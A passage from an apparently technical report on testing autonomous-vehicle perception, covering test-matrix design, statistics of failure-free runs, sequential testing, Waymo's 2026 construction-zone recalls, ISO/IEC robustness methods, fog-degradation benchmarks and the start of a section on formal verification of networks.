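Some rows of the matrix describe conditions that cannot occur together. Rain of 5 or 10 mm per hour soon wets an open road, which removes two of the nine pairings of rain and surface. Street lamps are normally off by day and in low sun, which removes four of the nine pairings of natural and street lighting. The planner should have a physical reason for every deletion. Low sun during a shower is unusual, but it happens, and a camera may well fail when glare and wet asphalt are combined, so those rows should stay.

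Unlike an impossible combination, a combination outside the ODD, such as rain of 15 mm per hour, may still occur on the road. ISO calls for tests inside the ODD, outside it and at its boundary. The tests at and beyond the boundary, where the system should refuse to start or bring the car to a safe stop, need their own rows.

### Covering every pair instead of every combination

Ten factors at three levels each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At ten minutes a run, a track team working around the clock would need 410 days to test each one once. The deletions above leave 25,515 combinations, which would take 177 days. The team would have to start again after a software update.

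Many failures, however, depend on only one or two conditions. In the spring of 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported that its cars could slow but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). This failure involves two conditions, the type of road and the water. A plan that includes every pair of levels at least once will therefore include this pair, whatever the other eight columns contain.

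In a smaller example, rain, natural light and clothing each have three levels, which gives 27 combinations. The nine runs below include every pair of levels from two different factors exactly once. Each cell gives the clothing for that run.

| | Day | Low sun | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | white | black | reflective strips |
| 5 mm per hour | black | reflective strips | white |
| 10 mm per hour | reflective strips | white | black |

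Each of the three kinds of clothing, including reflective strips, appears once with each kind of light and once with each level of rain.

Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 405 combinations to test. Each run covers 45 of them. Software can choose about fifteen runs that together cover all 405, although the exclusions can change the number of runs slightly. Testers call this pairwise or combinatorial testing.

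The nine-run table also shows the main weakness. It has no run with reflective strips at night in heavy rain, so a car that fails only when all three coincide would pass every test. Ten factors give 3,240 such combinations of three conditions, and each run covers 120 of them, so fifteen runs cover at most 1,800, or 56%. Covering them all takes at least 27 runs and in practice several dozen, still far fewer than the 59,049 needed to test every combination of all ten factors. The extra runs are worthwhile where a failure could kill someone, or for the few factors that engineers suspect of interacting.

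A pairwise plan also misses a failure that occurs at 50 km/h but not at the tested speeds of 40 and 60, and it does not test factors left out of the table. A severe problem can hide others. If the car hits the dummy in every run at 60 km/h, that third of the plan gives no information about the effects of clothing or rain. Because the levels of each factor appear about equally often, the share of failed runs does not estimate how often the car would fail in a city where it rains one day in ten.

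When a run fails, the tester does not know which of its ten conditions caused the failure. The tester usually then repeats the run with one condition at a time returned to normal, which takes about ten more runs. ISO's draft on statistical methods would require testers to measure each perturbation separately where possible, and then to test meaningful combinations. For the braking car, that would take 36 runs, with one in normal conditions, twenty with a single change each, and then the fifteen-run plan.

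### What a series without failures proves

So far each run happens only once. According to the flooded-lane recall, the cars "may slow but not stop", which suggests that they did not always fail, so a single run could easily have gone well.

Suppose the car has an unknown probability *p* of failing in a given condition. If the runs are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester finds the value of *p* at which such a clean series would have only a 5% chance, and treats it as the upper limit:

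*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the car's true failure probability were above this limit, fewer than one series in twenty would finish without a failure. For more than about 20 runs, the limit is close to 3/*n*.

| Runs, all successful | 95% upper limit on the failure probability | Chance that a car with a 1% failure probability gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 15 | 18% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% |
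| 299 | 1% | 5% |

Five clean runs, a common number on test tracks, are compatible with a car that fails almost half the time. The fifteen runs of the pairwise plan give an upper limit of 18% on the failure rate, but this applies to the average across the fifteen conditions. Each condition was run only once, so its own upper limit is 95%. To bring the limit below 5% for each condition separately, the team would need 15 × 59 = 885 clean runs, or about 18 eight-hour working days.

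The last column shows the risk for the manufacturer. A car that fails once in 100 runs is well below the 5% limit, yet it would fail a 59-run test that allows no failures almost half the time. A more forgiving plan uses more runs to support the same limit, allowing one failure in 93 runs or two in 124.

It also helps to record the distance at which the car stops, not only whether it passes. Five runs in which the car stops 3 m short of the pedestrian dummy are better evidence than five in which it stops 20 cm short, although both series count as five successes. Extrapolating from such margins is still risky with a neural network, because when the network misses the pedestrian altogether, the result goes from a 3 m margin to a collision with no intermediate values.

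The same arithmetic applies to distance. In April 2026 California approved rules that require makers of self-driving vehicles to complete 50,000 miles in each test phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a car had no failures of a given kind in 50,000 miles, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one per 16,700 miles. A test of that length is useful for catching frequent problems, but it is much too short to show that serious crashes are rare. It may also include very little driving in important conditions, such as heavy rain at night.

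### Why runs on one afternoon are not independent

The formula assumes that each run is an independent sample. On a test track, 59 runs in one afternoon share the sun's angle, the temperature of the asphalt, the dummy, the driver's habits and the dust on the lens. If the car fails only when the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, and the team stops testing at three o'clock, before the sun is that low, all 59 runs will succeed but will amount to only one observation of the effect of glare.

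Statisticians describe the similarity of runs within a group with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent runs and 1 if all runs in the group have the same outcome. With groups of *m* runs, the total is worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Take 60 runs, 20 on each of three days, with ρ = 0.3. They are worth about nine, and the upper limit on the failure probability rises from 5% to about 28%. If the team spreads the same 60 runs over 20 days, with three runs a day, they are worth about 37, and the limit is about 8%. These are rough figures. A series without failures offers no way to estimate ρ, so the planner has to take it from earlier tests or assume a pessimistic value.

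Testing on a few more days usually gives more information than doing a few more runs on the same days. The team can also change the car, the dummy and the track between groups of runs, and randomise the order of the conditions. If all the runs in rain come last, the effect of worn brakes or a dirty lens can be mistaken for an effect of rain. A test report should give the number of days, cars and sites along with the number of runs.

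### Comparing two systems, and stopping early

Developers more often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. For example, a team might compare two policies for a robot arm, each a neural network that turns camera images into movements. The new policy picks up a cup in 18 of 20 attempts (90%) and the old one in 14 of 20 (70%). If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still occur about 24% of the time. The team would need about 62 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 70%, at the usual 5% false-positive rate.

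Pairing makes better use of the attempts. For each pair, the team puts the cup in the same place under the same light and tries both policies in random order. Pairs in which both succeed or both fail don't show which policy is better. Suppose the new policy succeeds in every pair in which the old one does, and in four more. If the policies were equally good, all four of the pairs with different outcomes would favor the same policy one time in eight. This is stronger evidence than an unpaired comparison of the same 40 attempts, but still too weak for a firm conclusion.

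Looking at the results before deciding whether to continue inflates the error of an ordinary test. Testers may be tempted to do this because each attempt takes time, since a person has to put the cup back. Suppose a tester plans 59 braking runs with no failures allowed. After one failure, the tester extends the series to 93 runs and allows one failure, and after a second, to 124 runs and allows two. Under any one of these plans alone, a car with a 5% failure probability passes at most 5% of the time, but it passes about 9% of the time if the tester moves from one plan to the next.

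A sequential test allows for these looks in advance. Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s. The tester chooses two failure probabilities, for example 1% for an acceptable car and 5% for an unacceptable one, and keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score is the probability of the results so far if the car is acceptable, divided by their probability if it is not. Each success multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The car passes if the score reaches 19 and fails if it drops to 1/19. These limits keep the probability of each kind of wrong decision at about 5%.

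In the sequential test, a car that never fails passes after 72 runs. Each failure adds about 40 runs to the number needed to pass, and a car that fails its first two runs is rejected at that point. A fixed plan with the same risks of rejecting a good car and passing a bad one needs 181 runs and allows four failures. The sequential test takes roughly 110 runs on average to pass a car that fails 1% of runs and fewer than 100 to reject one that fails 5%, although it can sometimes take more than 181.

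The same method can compare the two robot policies. The team ignores ties and tests whether the new policy wins half of the remaining pairs or a larger share, for example 80%. Each win multiplies the score by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each loss multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The comparison ends after seven straight wins or four straight losses. It continues if the results are mixed, which is reasonable because the two policies are then hard to tell apart. Early stopping does not correct for dependent runs. Seven wins with the cup in the same spot may only show that the new policy is better at that spot.

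### Fixing the threshold before the first run

A sequential test has its stated error rate only if the tester chooses the stopping limits and the two values being compared before seeing any results. The tester also needs to set simpler thresholds in advance, because they could otherwise be fitted to the results.

A plan has to define a failure as well as fix the threshold. For the braking car, a failure could be any contact with the dummy, contact above 10 km/h, or detection at less than 26.2 m on a wet road. The plan should also state when a run is void, for example if a gust of wind moves the dummy by more than 10 cm. If testers decide this after the runs, they tend to look for gusts only in those that went badly. They should also agree in advance how to treat results so close to the limit that measurement uncertainty could change the verdict.

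Under ISO's draft, developers would set thresholds at the start of a project or, failing that, during design and development, based on the system's baseline performance. They would have to justify each threshold from the task, the domain, the use, and existing knowledge and practice. They would also have to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold, so that good daytime results don't hide poor results at night. The draft gives no standard values, so developers would have to find the justification elsewhere.

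One source is physics, as with the 26.2 m the car needs to stop. Another is comparison with an existing system or a careful human driver, which is easy to explain but inherits the baseline's weaknesses. The third is risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pedestrian crosses in front of the car in heavy rain once every 2,000 km, and that the company would tolerate one such collision per 10 million km. The car may then fail in at most one in 5,000 crossings. Showing this with 95% confidence would take nearly 15,000 runs without a failure, or 104 days of testing around the clock.

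No track team will do that for one condition. A company may therefore test against 5% because 59 runs are practical. This is defensible if the company states this reason and other evidence covers the gap between 5% and 0.02%, such as credible simulation or a second sensor that does not fail in the same conditions. Presenting 5% as the acceptable risk in the report would be misleading.

### What failures in the field add to the matrix

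The ten factors for the braking car came from a top-down approach, which starts with the domain and works down to its conditions. ISO's draft recommends this approach at the start of a project, before a finished machine exists. It is systematic but depends on the planners' imagination. In a bottom-up approach, engineers collect failures from real use and look for kinds of perturbation missing from their list. This finds what the planners missed, but usually after the public has already been exposed to the danger.

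In 2026 Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove into closed parts of American freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of the spring events. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction by driving between cones marking a closure in the adjacent lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

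Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

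Waymo issued two more recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that they covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

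ISO 34503 has a heading for temporary structures, so a planner starting from the domain would have had a place for roadworks. But if the only values in that column were "roadworks" and "no roadworks", the Phoenix ramps and the Bay Area cones would count as the same condition. The events suggest finer factors: how the closure is marked, whether it starts at the ramp or in the next lane, how far apart the cones stand, whether the car's map already shows the closure, and whether police are directing traffic.

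Waymo gave two causes for the spring events, and they need different tests. In some cases the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, which a tester can check for by varying the signs, cones and light. The second cause was giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. This can appear only when the car faces a closure and another hazard at the same time, such as a slow lorry ahead, so the matrix needs a column for competing hazards and the test has to be closed-loop.

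Field events are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. Thirteen cars entered closures in April and May, but the recall report does not include the number of closures the fleet passed correctly. The cars also ran similar software, so if several met the same cones on the same night, their entries are closer to one observation than to several independent ones.

The events also don't show which closures Waymo had tested, or how often. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company's cars had driven on California highways for years before it offered public freeway rides there, and that it expands using closed-course trials and phased road testing. A car that wrongly enters one closure in 1,000 would have a 74% chance of passing 299 independent test closures without a mistake, yet a large fleet of such cars would make this mistake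 regularly. A good overall record does not rule this out either. Potter reports Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but this is an average over all driving, most of it away from roadworks.

Before its cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that they detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, ABC News reported. This leaves open how many closures the evidence should cover and how many mistakes would be too many. Fifty-nine clean runs at 59 differently arranged closures would support a failure probability below 5%. That limit would be far too weak here, because a fleet that passes 1,000 closures a month could still drive into 50 of them. ISO's draft would require new, justified thresholds for risks discovered during development. Waymo and the regulator would be sensible to agree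 on theirs before the tests begin.

A company can also respond to a failure by shrinking the domain. After the flooded-lane problem, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. A smaller domain removes some rows from the matrix but adds others at the new boundary, where the tester has to check that the cars stay within the limits when the weather worsens.

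When engineers repair a failure, they often train the network on recordings of it. The original roadworks layout is then a weak test, because the network may have learned that particular row of cones. ISO's draft asks testers to keep test data independent of the training data as far as is reasonably practical. For roadworks, this means setting aside some layouts that the developers never see. Testers also need to repeat the old tests, because a car that has learned to slow down for every cone may now brake hard in front of following traffic.

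## Measuring how a perception model degrades

Once a team has chosen its test conditions, it needs to measure how much worse the perception network performs in each one. The most detailed proposal for a common method is the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, whose December 2025 text is public. The enquiry vote closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, and the standards website StandICT.eu still listed the document as a draft in September. The draft covers five statistical methods, including three that can lead to a pass or a fail and two that only compare networks.

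### The drop and its uncertainty

The simplest method is to measure the performance drop. Suppose a detector finds 92% of pedestrians in clear images and 84% in fog, a drop of 8 percentage points. Under ISO's draft, a system counts as robust to a perturbation if the drop is lower than a threshold the team fixed beforehand. With a threshold of 5 points, this detector would not count as robust to fog.

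If a detector's recall for pedestrians falls from 92% to 84%, the result can be reported as a drop of 8 percentage points, a relative drop of 8.7%, or a doubling of the share of pedestrians missed, from 8% to 16%. A test plan that sets a limit of "5%" without specifying which measure it means leaves room for dispute after the test.

The verdict also depends on how many pedestrians the team tested. With *n* different pedestrians in each set, the standard error of the drop is

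√[(0.92 × 0.08 + 0.84 × 0.16) / *n*]

and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. The interval is narrower if the same pedestrians appear in both sets, because differences between individuals then cancel out. The last column of the table assumes that fog makes the detector lose 9% of the pedestrians and find 1% that it had missed in clear air.

| Pedestrians per set | Interval, different pedestrians | Interval, same pedestrians |
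|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.7 to 14.3 points | 3.8 to 12.2 points |
| 500 | 4.0 to 12.0 points | 5.3 to 10.7 points |
| 2,000 | 6.0 to 10.0 points | 6.7 to 9.3 points |

With 200 pedestrians, the failure is not conclusive, because the true drop could well be below 5 points. With 500, it is conclusive only if both measurements use the same pedestrians.

A pass can be just as uncertain, and an uncertain pass is more dangerous. If the detector finds 88% of 200 pedestrians in fog, the measured drop is 4 points and the detector passes, although the interval extends to almost 10 points. In its overview of the field, ISO/IEC (2021) called for the decision to include a suitable statistical test, but the draft's rule for drops uses only the measured figure. A cautious tester would pass the detector only if the whole interval lay below the threshold. For a measured drop of 3 points, this requires about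 1,650 different pedestrians in each set. Thirty video frames of one person provide little more information than one frame, for the same reason that repeated runs on one afternoon provide little more than one run.

Now suppose that the team tested 1,000 pedestrians in each set and splits the results by distance.

| Distance | Pedestrians | Found in clear images | Found in fog | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
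| Up to 30 m | 600 | 582 (97%) | 570 (95%) | 2 points |
| Beyond 30 m | 400 | 338 (84.5%) | 270 (67.5%) | 17 points |
| All | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 840 (84%) | 8 points |

If only pedestrians within 30 m count, the detector passes, and the upper end of the interval (4.2 points) is also below the threshold. But this limit leaves out some pedestrians who matter, because the car's ODD extends to 60 km/h, and at that speed on a wet road it needs to detect a pedestrian 36.1 m away. The limit would be adequate at 50 km/h, where the required distance is 26.2 m. The draft allows teams to split results into regions if they justify the split, but a team that adds the distance limit after seeing the 8-point drop has in effect chosen whether its detector passes.

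When the distance to targets is unknown, results can be split by apparent size instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports results for drone detectors at ten fog levels, with separate figures for targets under 50 pixels across, from 50 to 90 pixels, and larger. Detectors often shrink an image before processing it, which can also make small targets disappear. The researchers therefore repeated the test on small targets at a higher resolution to find out how much of the loss came from the fog.

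### Three kinds of dataset

The draft distinguishes three kinds of dataset. A common dataset represents the conditions of normal use, and software then applies the perturbation, for example by adding fog to clear street images. Instance-level contrastive data consists of pairs that differ only in the perturbation, such as the same pedestrian on the same corner with and without fog. Set-level contrastive data consists of two separate collections, such as clear images from June and foggy ones from November.

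Artificial fog may differ from real fog. True pairs of clear and foggy images are hard to collect on a public street, because the pedestrian will have left by the time the fog arrives. Two separate collections can contain real weather but usually differ in other ways too. Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that foggy images contain fewer objects because fewer people and vehicles are out in fog. If the pedestrians in the November images also wear darker coats, the measured drop in performance includes the effect of the coats. The draft requires the perturbation to be the main difference between the two collections, which the tester can check by comparing the distances, sizes and clothing of the pedestrians in each.

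### Failure rates and rare failures

The second method suits perturbations that engineers understand well enough to model. They specify the response they expect, apply the perturbation to many test cases, and calculate the share of cases in which the network responds differently. They may expect the output to stay the same, which the draft calls stability, or to change only within a limit, which it calls sensitivity.

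In one hypothetical test, a detector is shown images of the same 500 pedestrians with and without artificial fog. It finds 460 in the clear images. In fog, it loses 45 of those but finds 5 it had missed. The performance drop is (45 − 5)/500, or 8 percentage points, while the failure rate is 45/460, or 9.8%. The failure rate is stricter because new detections don't offset lost ones.

A stability test of this kind can work without labels because the tester compares two outputs of the same network. This saves a great deal of work, but a pedestrian whom the detector misses in both images then counts as a success, and a detector that never finds anyone would get a perfect score. ISO/IEC warned that a stable system is not necessarily robust.

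The third method estimates the probability that a network violates a robustness property and compares it with a critical probability that the team sets in advance. It is useful when failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary test set. Suppose a team wants to know how often random variations in fog and sensor noise would make a detector miss a particular pedestrian. The detector's confidence is 0.9 in the clear image, and it drops any detection below 0.5. If one variation in a million causes a miss, random sampling would need about 18.5 million variations to estimate that probability with a relative standard error of 23%.

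Multilevel splitting, which Stefan Webb and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, produces an estimate faster. The test team generates 1,000 random variations and keeps the 100 with the lowest confidence. If a confidence of 0.85 separates these from the rest, the probability that a random variation falls below 0.85 is about one in ten. The team copies the 100 variations until it has 1,000 again and alters each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the confidence back above 0.85. It then keeps the lowest 100 again, which gives a new level with a probability of about one in 100. If the team reaches 0.5 after six rounds, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 20 small steps per copy, this takes about 100,000 runs of the network, and under ideal conditions the standard error is the same 23%.

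The estimate applies to one image and to the variations the team chose to generate. If real fog is patchier than simulated fog, the real probability may be quite different. The search can also miss a failure in a small pocket of variations surrounded by ones with high confidence. ISO acknowledges that such statistical methods can find examples of failure but, unlike some mathematical proofs, give no guarantee.

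The draft also suggests measuring the network's uncertainty, for example by its entropy, which is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one answer. With two possible answers, entropy is 1 bit if the network assigns 50% to each and 0.08 bits if it assigns 99% to one. The draft treats low entropy as a sign of robustness. This is weak evidence on its own, because a network that assigns 99% to "no pedestrian" has the same entropy whether or not the image contains one.

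### Measures for comparing networks

Separability metrics estimate the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's decision. Suppose the network's score for "pedestrian" exceeds its score for "background" by a margin *m*, and this margin can shrink by at most *L* for each unit of change in the image. No change smaller than *m/L* can then reverse the decision. With a margin of 2 and an *L* of 4, the limit is 0.5. *L* is hard to calculate for a large network, so the tester measures how steeply the margin changes at many sampled points and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the maximum. If the samples missed the steepest region, the real limit is lower than the estimate.

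Curvature analysis assumes that realistic images form a smooth surface within the huge space of possible inputs. The network maps this surface to another in its output space. On this view, a robust network should produce a simple output surface with little curvature, because small changes in the input then have less effect.

ISO recommends both kinds of measure only for comparing networks. This restriction makes sense because neither kind has an obvious link to a hazard. A team can work out from the stopping distance how many metres of warning the car needs, but it has no comparable way to set a limit on curvature.

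### From ImageNet-C to driving benchmarks

Testing on artificially corrupted images became routine after 2019, when Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each corruption had five levels of severity, which made 75 damaged copies of every photograph. For each corruption, they added up a network's error rates over the five levels and divided the total by that of AlexNet, an older network, so that the hardest corruptions would not dominate the average. For a second score, they first subtracted each network's error on clean images, to measure how much corruption increased its error.

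Researchers have since adapted the idea to other tasks and sensors. KITTI-C applies 27 corruptions to the camera images and lidar data of the driving benchmark KITTI. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) used KITTI-C's rain, fog and strong sunlight to test a detector trained only on undamaged data, and averaged the results over five severity levels.

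An average of this kind can hide the point at which performance drops sharply. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) removed random lidar points from the 6,019 validation samples of nuScenes, a set of urban driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They scored the detector by mean average precision. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots the share of detections that are correct against the share of objects found, as the confidence required for a detection to count varies. The mean is taken over classes such as cars and pedestrians. With lidar alone, the score fell from 64.7% to 56.9% when 60% of the points were removed and to 34.1% when 90% were removed, so about three-quarters of the loss came in the last third of the range.

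### Camera, lidar and the two combined

Developers often combine sensors, a technique called fusion, in the hope that one will compensate when another degrades. Kumar and colleagues tested this by degrading the data from one sensor at a time. They first blurred parts of the camera images in patterns taken from real dirty lenses. The camera-only system's score fell from 35.6% to 20.9%, while the fused system's fell only from 68.5% to 65.7%. When the camera images were intact but 90% of the lidar points were missing, the fused system's score fell to 50.1%. Fusion helped in both cases, but the system relied more on its lidar than on its camera.

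Fog is a harder test because it affects both sensors at once. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) added artificial fog to the camera images and lidar data of 1,497 KITTI scenes and tested pedestrian detection in clear air and at three levels of visibility. Plain fusion combines the confidence of the two detectors in the same way in all weather. Adaptive fusion uses a small extra network to estimate the local conditions from the camera image and adjust how much each sensor counts. The table shows average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

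| Conditions | Camera | Lidar | Plain fusion | Adaptive fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 75 m visibility | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 50 m visibility | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 30 m visibility | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Drop, clear to 30 m | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The lidar lost so much partly because its pulse has to cross the fog twice. In uniform fog with visibility *V*, about e^(−3*d*/*V*) of the light travels a distance *d* without being scattered or absorbed. At 30 m visibility, about 7% of the light from a pedestrian 26.2 m away reaches the camera directly. Only about 0.5% of a lidar pulse survives the round trip, if the fog weakens laser light at the same rate.

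Adaptive fusion performed best in every condition, but its score fell from 0.61 to 0.50, which is too large a drop to call "consistent", as the paper does. The adaptive part also had an advantage because Venkatachalam and colleagues trained it on fog from the same software and at the same three levels as in the test, while the two detectors were trained without fog. The results show that the method can learn to handle this artificial fog, but its performance in real fog remains an open question.

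More sensors do not always make a system more robust. *RAF* (2026) reports experiments in which adding a camera to systems with lidar and radar improved detection in normal weather, but helped little in bad weather and sometimes made detection worse. A team should therefore test the sensors separately and together, and degrade their data together wherever the weather would.

### Does artificial bad weather predict the real thing?

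Early critics of ImageNet-C objected that its corruptions might have little to do with real conditions. In reply, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) tested this objection on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every technique that improved performance on ImageNet-C also improved it on these photographs. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C results carry over to real blur, a fairly simple effect, but little evidence that they carry over to fog, whose density varies across a scene and whose effect grows with distance.

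In a broader comparison, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street image as road, person, sky and so on. All the networks had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of daytime street scenes. The researchers scored each one on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions at medium severity, and on ACDC, a set of real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across the networks, average scores on the artificial and real conditions had a correlation of 0.759, though the correlation varied widely between individual conditions.

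| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. A correlation of 0.349 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between networks. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to collect images of real conditions, but their results for fog and night contradict this. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern from a nearly identical analysis, so it adds little independent support.

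Agnihotri and colleagues compared scores, not drops in scores, and a generally better network tends to score higher on any set of images. Even the high correlations therefore do not establish that a drop of 8 points in artificial snow means a drop of 8 points in real snow, though they can help a developer choose between two networks.

Mohamed and Huang's results are another reason for caution about testing with artificial fog, although they concern training more than testing. They trained detectors on about 270,000 street images, either clear or with artificial fog, and then tested them on 1,140 images of real fog. The detectors trained on clear images had a mean average precision of 0.065, while those trained on artificial fog scored 0.063 with one density and 0.059 with several. On artificial fog, the detectors trained on clear images did noticeably worse than they had in clear weather,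 while both kinds of fog training led to scores of about 0.319. A developer with only artificial fog to test on would probably have chosen a fog-trained detector and gained nothing in real fog. However, the real images also came from a different region and camera, which may explain much of the drop in all three scores.

Artificial fog that looks more realistic to people is not necessarily more useful for perception models. In 440 comparisons, 22 volunteers judged Mohamed and Huang's fog more realistic than an older kind 93% of the time. But detectors trained first on Mohamed and Huang's fog and then on real fog did not perform significantly better than detectors trained first on the older kind.

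Some developers check their artificial weather against measurements. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusted artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fell within the range of real photographs. The paper states that this checks appearance and does not show whether the same networks would perform best in real weather. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset with three densities of fog, advises users to confirm any result on real measurements. It deliberately leaves the radar data undamaged, so comparisons on this dataset could overstate the performance of systems that rely on radar.

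Artificial weather is still useful for finding weaknesses and checking a network after every change, because it is cheap, repeatable and the easiest way to get exact pairs. Before using it to decide whether a network passes, a team should run several networks on both artificial and real fog and compare the drops in performance. If the drops differ, the team has to base the decision on tests in real fog, on the road or in a test chamber.

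### How a weak system can pass

The main weakness of a limit on the drop in score is that it can pass the worst system and reject better ones. In the fog results of Venkatachalam and colleagues, a limit of 0.10 would pass the camera-only system, which lost only 0.06. It would fail both fused systems, although they detected pedestrians better than the camera at every level of fog. A sensible plan therefore also sets a minimum score in fog, for example that the detector must find at least 95% of pedestrians within 36 m.

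A laboratory cannot take such a minimum from the draft, which sets no numerical limits. LNE's *AI robustness evaluation based on testing datasets*, a service from the French testing laboratory for farming and food processing, checks whether software gives the right outputs "in all foreseeable normal conditions of operation". The customer and the laboratory still have to agree which conditions are foreseeable and how many wrong outputs are acceptable. A European draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is also in preparation, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It is not specific to any sector either, so it is unlikely to contain a figure for detecting pedestrians in fog.

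A team can also weaken its threshold by repeating the process. In the 2021 ISO/IEC workflow, a team that misses its objective returns to an earlier step, where it may revise the tests or "modify or add metrics". This is reasonable during development, when a failure may reveal that the metric was badly chosen. But if the team changes the metric and rescores the same images, it already knows roughly what the result will be. The team should use new images for the final test and report the earlier failures.

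A network's robustness can also change when engineers store its weights with fewer digits, which they often do to make it run fast enough on a car's computer. The draft recommends testing the effect of such changes statistically. It also requires operators to keep collecting representative data once the network is in use and to check it against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

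Finally, the draft covers only neural networks, while a car's perception usually includes other software. A conventional tracking program, for example, can fill in scattered missed detections but can't make up for a late first detection. The same 8-point drop in fog may therefore delay braking a great deal or hardly at all. The team can find out by also measuring, at the tracker's output, how much the fog delays the first detection.

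## Proving that a network stays within bounds

Testing a detector in fog checks only the images used in the test. If the detector fails on one in ten million of the variations that fog and sensor noise can produce, a tester who samples a million of them will most likely see no failure. A formal method uses mathematics to check every input in a stated region at once. ISO/IEC 24029-2, the 2023 standard on applying such methods to neural networks, describes three steps: engineers express the network as a mathematical function, write the requirement as a precise statement, and run a tool on both. The tool returns a proof that the requirement holds throughout the region, a counterexample (a specific input that breaks it), or no answer. If it returns no answer, the requirement is neither proved nor disproved, and the network may well meet it.

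### Four kinds of property

A proof must show that a stability or sensitivity requirement holds for every input in the region, not only for a sample of test cases. A stability requirement might be that a detector keeps the label "pedestrian" when any pixel becomes up to 2% brighter or darker. Engineers can ask whether this holds for a given region, or how large the region can become before it fails. Sensitivity requirements suit networks that return a number. For example, a distance may be allowed to change by at most 1 m.

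Relevance ranks the inputs by their effect on the output. In ISO/IEC's example, engineers check whether a network recognises a vehicle mainly by pixels on the vehicle itself, such as those showing its wheels. Relevance is harder to prove or disprove than the other properties because experts can disagree about which ranking is acceptable. The standard recommends agreeing on a way to settle such disputes, for instance by a vote. Reachability concerns whether a machine that a network controls can ever enter a forbidden state, or reach a goal, over many steps of operation.

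Most proofs are local, meaning they cover a small region around one test image. A proof that a network still recognises one car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees does not extend to another car. A global proof covers all valid inputs, but engineers must first say which inputs are valid. This is feasible for distances and speeds but much harder for images, because most combinations of pixels are noise with no right answer.

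### A proof small enough to do by hand

Suppose a tiny network computes a car's acceleration command from two sensor readings:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

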